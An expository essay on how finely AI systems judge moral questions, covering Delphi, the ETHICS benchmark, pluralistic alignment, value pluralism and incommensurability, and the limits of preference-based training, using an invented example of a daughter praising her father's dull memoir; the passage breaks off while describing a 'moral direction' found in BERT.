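# How finely AI systems evaluate moral questions, and how well they represent the range of human moral judgement

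## Ways in which a moral evaluation can be coarse or fine

A moral evaluation is any output of an AI system that judges an action or option morally. It can be a verdict, a rating, a ranking of several options, or a judgement with reasons. Chatbots produce moral evaluations when users ask for advice, and developers build such evaluations into other software, for example to catch hate speech or to stop an automated player in a text game from taking harmful actions. The granularity of an evaluation is the number of distinctions it can express. A system is coarse if it can only answer "right" or "wrong", and finer if it can separate a white lie from a fraud or give the considerations on each side. People disagree about many moral questions, and they often give different reasons even where they agree. Granularity limits how much of that variety an evaluation can represent.

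*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses lying to protect a loved one's feelings as an example of two competing norms, that it is wrong to lie and that it is wrong to hurt the people one loves. Suppose a retired man has spent two years writing a memoir and asks his daughter what she thinks of it. She found it dull but tells him she loved it. An AI system's evaluation of her lie could take at least four forms. The numbers in the table and all later numbers about the memoir are invented.

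| Form | Evaluation of the daughter's lie |
|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Acceptable |
| Rating | 3, on a scale from 1 (clearly wrong) to 5 (clearly fine) |
| List of reasons | For: it spares him pain and honours his effort. Against: it is a lie, he trusted her to be frank, and he may act on what she said. |
| Distribution of verdicts | Of 100 people, 55 answer "acceptable", 30 "wrong" and 15 "it depends on his plans for the book" |

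Each form leaves something out. A rating of 3 could mean that the matter is trivial, or that it is serious and has strong reasons on both sides. If the 3 is an average over many people, everyone may have chosen 3, or half may have chosen 1 and half 5. The list of reasons doesn't show how much each one matters, so two people could accept every reason on it and still disagree about the lie. The distribution shows how common each verdict is, but not the reasons for it.

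### Scale, considerations, people and details

An evaluation can be coarse in its output scale, the moral considerations it includes, the range of people whose views it represents, or the details of the situation it takes into account. These vary independently, so a 100-point rating may come without reasons, and a detailed list of reasons may reflect the views of one small group.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of moral knowledge that uses both a coarse output scale and a fine one. In one task, a model predicts only whether the narrator clearly should not have done something, so petty theft and murder receive the same label. In another, the model gives each scenario a number for how pleasant it is. Learning on one's birthday that one has cancer should score higher than learning it on one's wedding day, a difference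 that would be lost if the only labels were "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 to predict people's moral judgements of everyday situations, illustrates the other three respects. On considerations, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you are Mormon and for drinking coffee if you are pregnant. The first answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a health worry, but Delphi's output doesn't distinguish them. Jiang and colleagues defend mixing moral norms with social conventions by citing recent moral psychology, in which some researchers deny that there is a coherent line between the two. That is a reason to collect both kinds of judgement, but it doesn't justify leaving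 the grounds for them out of the answer.

A moral evaluation can be coarse by missing differences between groups of people. Delphi returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. The judgements in its training data came mainly from crowdworkers in the United States.

By contrast, Delphi made unusually fine distinctions based on the details of a situation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint that introduced the system, lists its verdicts on ignoring a phone call: ignoring your parents is rude, but okay if they abandoned you, and ignoring your boss during working hours is wrong, unless you are in a meeting. The team also wrote 259 situations with added context and compared Delphi's verdicts with those of human participants. The added context shifted both sets of verdicts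 in the same direction every time, but the size of the shift matched in only 74.5% of cases.

Responding to details is only useful if the details matter morally, and a system can draw many distinctions in the wrong places. The same preprint reports that Delphi accepted practising drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but found it rude at 12:30, and that it rejected genocide but accepted it "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives another series, about buying Christmas presents for one's children: spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful.

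### How a language model produces a moral judgement

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, and it includes advice columns, sermons, court reports and forum quarrels, so the model picks up patterns of moral talk without anyone having written moral rules for it. Most of the people who wrote the text never agreed to this use of it or knew about it, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

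Developers then tune the model on human preferences. In the common method, annotators rank two or more answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they ranked higher more probable. Ziems and colleagues observe that the alignment literature treats these annotators' judgements as "human preferences", while project managers and clients often choose which values the annotators should prioritise. Developers usually pool the rankings. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of language models in organisational decisions, warns that pooling may build a consensus value system into the model. In the memoir case, if slightly more than half of the annotators prefer a reply that excuses the daughter, the pooled rankings favour that reply, and a model trained hard to produce the best-scoring answer may give it almost every time.

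When a user asks about the memoir, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If a token *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the next token must be "acceptable" or "wrong", with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. The split becomes about 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "acceptable" approaches 100%.

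Researchers can get more than one verdict from a model by repeated sampling, which means asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. The result looks like the last row of the table above, but by itself it is not evidence about what people think. The split moved from 70–30 to 84–16 because someone changed a setting, while human opinion about the memoir stayed the same. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the related point that a wide spread in a model's predictions may reflect real human disagreement or only uncertainty that doesn't correspond to any human views. Researchers can tell which only by comparing the predictions with human answers.

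### ETHICS and Delphi

Before 2020, most attempts to give machine-learning systems something like ethics were narrow, such as mathematical fairness criteria for a particular task, safety constraints for a robot, or empathy in a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a broader test, and ETHICS covers five areas with more than 130,000 examples. In the justice tasks, a model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable. The deontology tasks test its judgement of duties that follow from requests and roles, for example whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses a person from walking it. In the virtue task, the model identifies which character traits a scenario exemplifies. It gives the pleasantness scores described above in the utilitarianism task, and judges whether the narrator clearly did wrong in the commonsense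 task.

The benchmark deliberately leaves out disagreement. Crowdworkers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and relabelled the short examples, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A typical remaining case is "taking a penny from the street is usually fine, taking cash from a wallet on the street is not". The restriction is reasonable, because a model's answer can only fairly be marked wrong if most people would accept the benchmark's answer. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, which suggests that people in different countries mostly agree on the clear cases.

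The test was hard for models at the time. The best of them, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test set and 47.9% on a harder set from which the researchers had removed superficial cues. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3% and 32.3%. (In the justice, duty and virtue tasks, a model scored only if it answered a whole group of related examples correctly.) These results are now of historical interest, but a smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on granularity. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 scenarios that had divided Reddit users, and measured how often a model was less confident about one of these than about a clear one. Guessing would score 50%, and three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. The models had learned to predict the majority's verdict on easy cases, but this gave them little ability to tell which cases were hard.

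The five categories have stayed in use longer than those models. *JETHICS* (2025), a dataset for testing ethical understanding in Japanese, also has sections on utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality.

Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to return one answer per situation, either yes or no or a short phrase such as "it's rude". Its developers trained it on people's judgements of particular cases rather than on general moral principles, because they thought that machines could not yet weigh such principles against each other in messy situations and that scientists should not choose them for everyone. They took this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements of such cases. The team compiled about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements from existing datasets into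 the Commonsense Norm Bank. Most came from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for situations from Reddit forums, short stories and the "Dear Abby" advice column. The bank also includes part of ETHICS.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in the prompt. Its public demonstration drew more than four million queries. Visitors quickly got Delphi to give racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website carried a disclaimer within days. According to Carnegie Council, users soon also had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

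The most sustained objection came from Talat and colleagues, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and in the conference paper of the following year. They object partly to who the annotators were. Where the source datasets give demographic information, the annotators are overwhelmingly white and American, and all the sources rely to some degree on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. Their other objection, under the heading "The Tyranny of the Mean", would apply even if the annotators were perfectly representative. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average comes close to the truth because there is a true weight, but Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions are of that kind. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model that averaged opinion there would return it as a moral judgement. They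 add that moral views change through argument, and that a system that gives the current average as its judgement leaves no room to contest it.

When they revised their preprint, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think and does not tell anyone what to do. They compared it with the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. To the complaint that Delphi learned from contradictory opinions, they answered that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting intuitions and works towards consistent principles, a method known as reflective equilibrium. They also argued that no approach can represent every viewpoint at once. The journal version is more careful about scope, describing Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants who are mostly educated and white.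 It also recommends adding top-down principles to correct shared prejudices.

The comparison with a survey is the weakest part of this reply. The World Values Survey breaks its results down by country or region, so a reader can see whose views they are. Delphi returned "it's rude" without indicating who thought so or how many disagreed. The appeal to reflective equilibrium is partly sound, because a method can reach a consistent result from inputs that disagree, but Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way reflective equilibrium requires. The claim that a system cannot represent all viewpoints at once holds for a system that gives one verdict, but it is much less convincing for one that returns a distribution, which the same preprint lists as a direction for future work.

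### Three kinds of pluralism and the human reference

By 2024 researchers had begun to treat disagreement as something models should represent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguished three ways to do this, and later work has largely kept its terms.

Overton pluralism is the aim that an answer covers the range of views that people hold or regard as defensible. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as open to discussion. Asked about the memoir, an Overton-pluralistic model could explain in a single reply why many people find the lie kind, why others find it disrespectful, and why some would first want to know whether the father plans to pay for a print run. Definitions differ on which views an answer should include. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* requires all the "reasonable" answers, so someone has to decide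 what is reasonable, whereas Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that people hold or accept the views.

Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model faithfully takes a stated perspective when asked to. If a user asks for the view of someone who thinks that lying is always wrong, the reply should condemn the daughter's lie, and for that person's reasons. A model can reach the correct verdict in the wrong way. *Whose Alignment?* reports that in one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding made similarly accurate final decisions.

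Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model give each answer about as often as a stated population does. Wu and Bodhwani write this as *P<sub>M</sub>*(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P<sub>H</sub>*(*y* | *x*, *g*), where *P<sub>M</sub>* and *P<sub>H</sub>* are the probabilities that the model and the people in group *g* give answer *y* to question *x*. Over many samples, a model that met this aim for the memoir would answer "acceptable" 55% of the time, "wrong" 30% and "it depends" 15%. If 98% of people agree about a case, the model should give their answer almost every time.

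A model can meet any one of these aims and fail the others. A model that always replies with the same balanced paragraph covers all three positions, but a user cannot learn from it that "acceptable" is nearly twice as common as "wrong", or get the strict view of lying by asking for it. A model that gives one-word answers in the proportions 55, 30 and 15 has the distribution right, but each user sees a single verdict without reasons, and the proportions may stay the same when a user asks for a particular perspective. A third model might follow every such request and still answer "acceptable" each time nobody specifies a perspective. Which failure matters depends on the use. A randomly drawn verdict is little help to someone who wants advice about her father, even if the draws match public opinion. A researcher who wants to estimate public opinion needs the proportions, which the balanced paragraph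 does not give.

All three aims also need a human reference, the people whose judgements define success. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between whole populations, countries or regions, and subgroups such as an age band. Their small calculation, applied here to the memoir with only two answers allowed, shows why the choice matters. If older and younger people each make up half of a population, and 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group accept the lie, the share for the whole population is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A model that reverses the groups, with 20% for older people and 80% for younger people, also arrives at 0.5, so it matches the whole population exactly even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

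Finer groups would expose the error, but they require more data. A survey that supports a good estimate for women may include very few women of a given age and religion, and a model's confident answers for such a group may reflect differences that don't exist. The research so far is uneven in how finely it divides people. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found 29 that stated both an aim and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 pursued more than one combination of aim and reference, which gave 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries used an undivided population as the reference, which can be a sample from a single country. None of the classified works checked whether an answer covers the views held within each country or subgroup.

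## Whether one score can stand for several moral considerations

People disagree with each other about cases like the memoir, but a single person can also be divided. The daughter may see that her lie is both kind and dishonest, and to rate it from 1 to 5 she has to decide how much each counts. Whether any such number could be correct depends on what moral value is like, which philosophers have long disputed.

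### One basic value or several

Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, and that other things matter because they contribute to it. In Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism the ultimate value is pleasure, so honesty is good only as far as it increases pleasure or reduces pain. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to each other or to a single "supervalue". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains reduction with the example of a painting, whose beauty reduces to pleasure if being beautiful is only a matter of pleasing the people who look at it. The same dispute arises for theories that start from duties. As Elinor Mason explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), one can read Kant as deriving every duty from one principle, whereas W. D. Ross thought that there were several basic duties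 with nothing in common.

Isaiah Berlin argued that people cannot fully realise all the basic values at once. Justice may require punishing a criminal when mercy would mean forgiving him, and a society may have to give up some liberty for equality. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker based their arguments for pluralism on regret. If two options differed only in how much they offered of the same thing, nobody would have a reason to regret choosing the larger amount. But a daughter who was right to deceive her father to spare his feelings can reasonably regret deceiving him. Pluralists explain her regret by saying that kindness and honesty are different values, so being kind doesn't make up for being dishonest.

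Moral pluralism differs from relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can say that some things people prize have no moral value, and *Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) describes the view as accepting rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. Moral pluralism also differs from political pluralism, which concerns how far a government may restrict people's freedom to live by their values. A monist can defend toleration on grounds other than moral pluralism.

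Disagreement between people doesn't establish pluralism either. Two followers of Bentham may disagree about the daughter's lie because they have different expectations of how the father will react, while a single pluralist can feel torn between values without disagreeing with anyone. AI researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces value pluralism as the idea that different values can lead to different but potentially equally valid decisions. That is a further claim, since there could be several basic values and still one right decision in every case.

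### The small-improvement argument

Pluralism by itself doesn't rule out a single score. Williams called it a "baseless" assumption that people can weigh two considerations only if the two share a common measure, noting that people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other. James Griffin suggested that there could be a single scale of worth without a single value behind it. Even if kindness and honesty have no common unit, so that nobody can say how much better one option is, it may still be possible to rank the options. Showing that a score must fail requires cases where the options can't even be ranked.

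In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call the options in such cases incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. (Chang reserves the word for values that lack a common unit.) The best-known argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa put it forward in 1974, and Joseph Raz later applied it to someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. For the memoir, it would run as follows.

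1. Telling the father she loved the book is neither better nor worse than telling him frankly that it is dull.
2. Telling him she loved it and also pointing out the spelling mistakes is slightly better than only telling him she loved it.
3. Telling him she loved it and pointing out the spelling mistakes is still not better than telling him frankly that it is dull.
4. Therefore the original lie and the frank answer are not equally good.

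The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. This is a problem for any score *s* meant to be higher exactly when an option is better. By the first premise, neither *s*(lie) nor *s*(frank) is higher, so, as ordinary numbers, they must be equal. By the second premise, *s*(lie with corrections) is greater than *s*(lie), so it is also greater than *s*(frank). The score therefore ranks the corrected lie above frankness, which contradicts the third premise. Recalibrating the score or using a finer scale doesn't help, because two numbers are always equal if neither is greater.

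The second premise is the least controversial, since one can choose a change that is clearly an improvement. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) considers an objection to it using an example that compares a legal career with a philosophical one. The improvement is an extra $1,000 in the lawyer's salary, and the objection is that this might make it a better legal career without making it a better career. Chang replies that the argument works just as well with two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law.

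### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

The other two premises are more doubtful. Donald Regan and others reply that one option may be better, or the two exactly equal, even though we can't tell. In that case the daughter knows that she can't decide, but she doesn't know that the lie is neither better nor worse than frankness.

Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. You might judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. Chang may well be right about drinks, but nobody has the same authority over whether a lie is justified. In her other example, which is closer to a moral judgement, an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work at length, takes advice from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown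 more talent. Chang argues that the members then have positive evidence that neither is better, so anyone who says they simply don't know which is better must explain why careful people so often make this mistake. The example shows that such a judgement can be reasonable, but not that it is true, so in moral cases it is still possible that one option is better and we don't know which.

John Broome defends a different reply, based on vagueness, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a 2022 volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those at the purple end definitely aren't, but some in the middle are neither, because "redder than" is vague. Broome treats a vague term as a package of precise versions, which he calls sharpenings.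 A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. A colour in the middle of the series may be redder than the orange on one sharpening and less red on another.

Broome thinks that "better than" works the same way. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. If the journey is easy enough, leaving is definitely better, and if it is dangerous enough, staying is. In between, it may be indeterminate which is better, and it may remain so if the journey becomes slightly safer. The small-improvement argument then fails, because it is not definitely true that neither option is better (its first premise) or that leaving is still not better once the journey is slightly safer (its third).

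Broome's original case for this view rested on what he called the collapsing principle. It says that if *X* is definitely not better than *Y*, but it is not definite that *Y* is not better than *X*, then *Y* is definitely better. If the principle holds for every comparison, no two options can be definitely neither better nor worse than each other and also definitely not equal. Broome now accepts that it has exceptions. Luke Elson gave one based on his own holiday preferences. He prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise size doesn't matter to him. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, while it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle wrongly implies that France is definitely better.

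Broome regards the example as contrived but still finds the principle attractive for common cases. He also offers evidence that doesn't depend on the principle. As the student's journey gets safer, the case for leaving seems to get steadily stronger, even in the range where neither option is definitely better. Vagueness can explain this, because leaving comes out better on more and more sharpenings. If leaving were definitely not better in that range, it would be less clear what was increasing. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive too. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view without using the collapsing principle, and others favour the view because it adds little to what everyone already accepts, that words like "better" are vague.

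Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the options are incomparable. She proposes a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good, and calls it being "on a par". She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

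The argument resembles an old paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument similarly depends on the vagueness of "comparable with", and that Chang's defence covers only one of the ways vagueness could undermine it. This objection is serious, but parity could exist even if the argument fails. Wlodek Rabinowicz has given a clearer account of what parity would be. As Andersson and Hsieh report it, one thing is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may rationally prefer either.

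If that is right, two people can disagree about the memoir without either being mistaken. The dispute between these views is unresolved, but the views imply different standards for an accurate evaluation.

| View of a hard case | What is true of the lie and the frank answer | A suitable output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which | An estimate with its uncertainty |
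| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | The range of rankings that the vague standard allows |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | A statement that either preference is reasonable |
| Incomparability | No positive comparison holds between them | The considerations on each side, without a ranking |

An exact score, given alone, is misleading on all four views. If the problem is ignorance, a correct score exists and the only fault is false precision. On the other three views, there is no single correct ranking that more data could reveal.

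### What the total leaves out

An example shows what a single score loses, even with these questions unsettled. Suppose the daughter's lie scores +3 for kindness and −3 for honesty, while changing the subject scores 0 for both. Each option totals 0, but only the lie involves a conflict between kindness and honesty. A system that stores only the totals cannot show a user which option needs some thought.

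Someone who has only the totals also can't update the evaluation when one consideration becomes more important. Suppose the father says that he is about to pay for a print run and wants frank comments, so honesty should now count double. The lie's total becomes 3 − 6 = −3, and changing the subject stays at 0. These new totals can't be worked out from the two original zeros, because the calculation requires both scores for each option. The same problem arises if two users ask about the lie and one cares twice as much about honesty as the other.

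Separate scores can reproduce the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Let the total be the kindness score plus *w* times the honesty score, and suppose any weight *w* from 0.8 to 1.2 is reasonable. The lie's total then runs from +0.6 to −0.6, so it beats changing the subject at some weights and loses at others. If pointing out the spelling mistakes raises the lie's kindness score to 3.2, its total runs from +0.8 to −0.4. The corrected lie beats the original at every reasonable weight, but it still beats changing the subject only at some. A system that fixed *w* at 1 would report a tie between the original lie and changing the subject, and would rank the corrected lie above both.

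Two scores and a range of weights are still a simplification. Adding the scores assumes that kindness contributes the same amount whatever else is going on. G. E. Moore rejected this assumption because he thought the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, praise may no longer seem kind if the father later discovers it was false. Someone or some system also has to assign the scores, and a score of −3 for honesty doesn't show whether the problem is the false statement, the father's trust or what he will do with the book.

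A monist could answer that only the total matters. If pleasure is the one ultimate value, then +3 and −3 are pleasure gained and pleasure lost, and an action that produces both is no better or worse than one that produces neither. The regret that Williams and Stocker describe need not refute this. Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between giving one person five units of pleasure and giving another ten. Someone who rightly chooses the ten can still regret that the other person got nothing. Mason objects that, on the monist's own theory, the other person getting nothing isn't a moral loss, because one person's pleasure matters only as pleasure and the choice produced more of it. The monist has explained why people feel regret, but not why they might think they have wronged someone.

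Monists also claim that their theory explains more. A pluralist who lists kindness, honesty and loyalty has not explained what makes them values, while a monist has. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles isn't better if the values really are plural. I doubt that simplicity can settle the question, but a developer doesn't need to settle it. A monist who counts only pleasure must still predict who will feel it, when and why, and these predictions change with the facts. Mason also notes that monists can separate what makes an action right from how people should make decisions. Someone who believes that only pleasure matters may still advise people, or program a machine, to consider honesty separately if that leads to better choices.

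### Choosing without a full ranking

A more practical objection is that every decision requires ranking the options. The daughter has to say something to her father, and a content filter must either block a message or let it through. A list of considerations with no total score seems not to be enough to choose between them.

A choice doesn't always require a complete ranking, though. Andersson and Hsieh distinguish two standards for a justified choice. Under optimisation, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, so neither of two incommensurable options qualifies. Maximisation, in Amartya Sen's sense, requires only that no alternative is better, so either option is justified. Raz likewise held that reasons often make several options eligible without requiring one of them. Mason worries that picking without a further reason may be fine for a banana and a pear but seems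 too arbitrary for a moral decision. Thomas Nagel's answer was that people can use judgement where general principles don't settle the matter, which describes what wise people do but doesn't give a programmer instructions to follow.

Permitting either option also causes trouble when choices come in a series. In Broome's version, Sartre's student can stay with his mother or make a fairly safe journey to Britain, and on the first day he stays. The next day the safe route has closed, and he chooses a more dangerous journey over staying. He never chooses a worse option, but he ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. Broome suggests that the intention formed on the first day should normally persist unless the student reconsiders it. Chang thinks the student can give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. An AI system that approved each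 step without any record of the earlier ones would have neither safeguard.

A decision needs some rule for choosing one option, but the evaluation behind it can contain much more than the rule uses. A system can keep the scores for kindness and honesty, the reasons for them and the range of reasonable weights, and combine them only when it has to act. If it keeps only the total, it cannot recover the separate scores. When one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in one, it scores higher under any positive weights, so a simple sum is enough to choose between them. The extra detail matters when the considerations conflict, when someone may want to challenge the result, or when the same evaluation will serve people with different priorities.

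*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public documents, uses the term "moral compression" for translating varied moral languages and disagreements into a principle, label, score or ordered list. It describes this as useful, because developers can count and rank the results, but also as an exercise of power, because whoever chooses the form decides which disagreements people can still act on.

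### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Training on human preferences compresses moral judgements into a single score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences lose much of the content of human values, and that representing preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, neglects the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale.

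Suppose two annotators both prefer a reply that excuses the daughter to one that condemns her. One thinks kindness matters more than honesty in this case. The other thinks she should have told the truth but finds the condemning reply needlessly harsh. Their preferences are identical, so a model that learns only from preferences can't tell the two reasons apart. It may then learn to excuse lies, even though the second annotator objected only to the tone.

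The point about incommensurability applies to the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into scores. The model gives each option one score, and the predicted odds that people prefer one option to another depend only on the difference between the two scores. If annotators choose the lie over frankness half the time, the two options get equal scores. If they choose the lie with spelling corrections over the plain lie 90% of the time, the model must predict that they will also choose it over frankness 90% of the time. Someone who accepts the small-improvement argument would expect a figure much closer to 50%. Researchers could test this by asking annotators to make all three comparisons.

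Defenders of preferences have good replies. A developer could collect many comparisons in which kindness, honesty and tone vary separately, and estimate from the choices how much each one counts. It would then be possible to infer some of the reasons from the choices, provided the developer had thought to vary the right considerations. Choices may also be better evidence than explanations, since people can invent a respectable reason afterwards. And a theory based on preferences need not treat them all equally. Griffin counted only informed desires, although he saw that this shifts attention from the desire to the qualities of the thing desired. But a theory that excludes cruel or misinformed preferences needs a standard for excluding them that doesn't itself come from preferences.

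Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by AI systems negotiate standards for them, based on each system's social role, such as general assistant. This would make some evaluations easier, because honesty may matter more in an editor's role than in a daughter's. Values would still conflict within a role, since the negotiators would have to decide how an assistant should answer a user who asks for both comfort and the truth.

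### Whether a system should mirror disagreement

Preserving everyone's reasons does not settle whether a system should reproduce their disagreements in its answers. Most tests assume that a model should match some human standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference such as crowdworkers' labels or expert opinion. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable regardless of whether they matched a reference, and 13 tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook.

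Snoswell and colleagues argue that a single ground truth cannot be attained outside extreme cases. Reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and different ways of pooling their judgements give different results. They would ask whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it has the right answer. A reasonable agent in their sense reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The justifications it gives should also be its real reasons for its verdicts, but none of the 69 papers investigated whether they were.

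Reasonable disagreement doesn't prove that there is no moral truth, since people may disagree because they don't know what it is. Snoswell and colleagues need only the weaker claim that researchers can't establish that truth well enough to use it as an answer key. Their proposal still requires one kind of answer key, because someone must decide which verdicts fall outside the acceptable range. Fixed labels remain a sensible test for clear cases, such as those in ETHICS. For example, a model that approves of taking cash from a stranger's wallet is wrong, even though reasonable people disagree about other moral questions.

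Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) give another reason why matching people's answers is not enough. Their *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. A model could reproduce the split over the memoir because it had seen similar surveys in training. To test whether a model responds to the right features, the paper recommends using new cases that vary both relevant and irrelevant details. In an example from UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication that interviewed one of the co-authors, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

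The same paper treats moral pluralism as a challenge for systems used around the world, and suggests that a global initiative may have to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would keep developers from marking a model wrong merely because it follows a custom they don't share. But the tests could also present a majority's prejudice as a moral judgement, which is the danger Talat and colleagues saw in Delphi. Value pluralism doesn't justify doing that, because it is the view that there are several real values, not that everything a population approves of is one of them.

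There is still a case for telling users how people disagree and why. The majority can be wrong, but so can the developers who would correct it, and a system that gives millions of users the same verdict on a contested question may discourage them from thinking about it. Disagreement can also reveal a consideration that the developers overlooked. A system can report people's views without endorsing each one in proportion to its popularity. It could tell the daughter that most people would accept her lie, and also that her father's plans for the book give her a strong reason to be frank.

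How much weight a disagreement deserves depends on the reasons for it. Of the 30 people in 100 who call the lie wrong, some may object only because they believe the father is about to spend his savings on a print run, and they would change their minds if he weren't. Others may think a daughter owes her father the truth whatever he plans to do. The 30% figure doesn't show how many people hold each view.

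## Choosing how many moral categories to use

To count how many people call the daughter's lie wrong for each reason, a researcher has to sort their stated reasons, or rationales, into categories. A fixed list of these categories is called a value taxonomy. If "harm" is the only category, worry about the father's savings and anger that he was deceived may get the same label. If the list has separate entries for honesty, candour and transparency, two annotators may label the same sentence differently. Published lists range from a single category to more than 3,000, and the kind of evidence given for the number varies.

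### A single moral scale

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to find morality inside a language model, reported a single dimension, a "moral direction", in BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The team put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed the point for each. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the points were most spread out. A phrase's position on that line was its moral score, scaled so that killing people scored −1.

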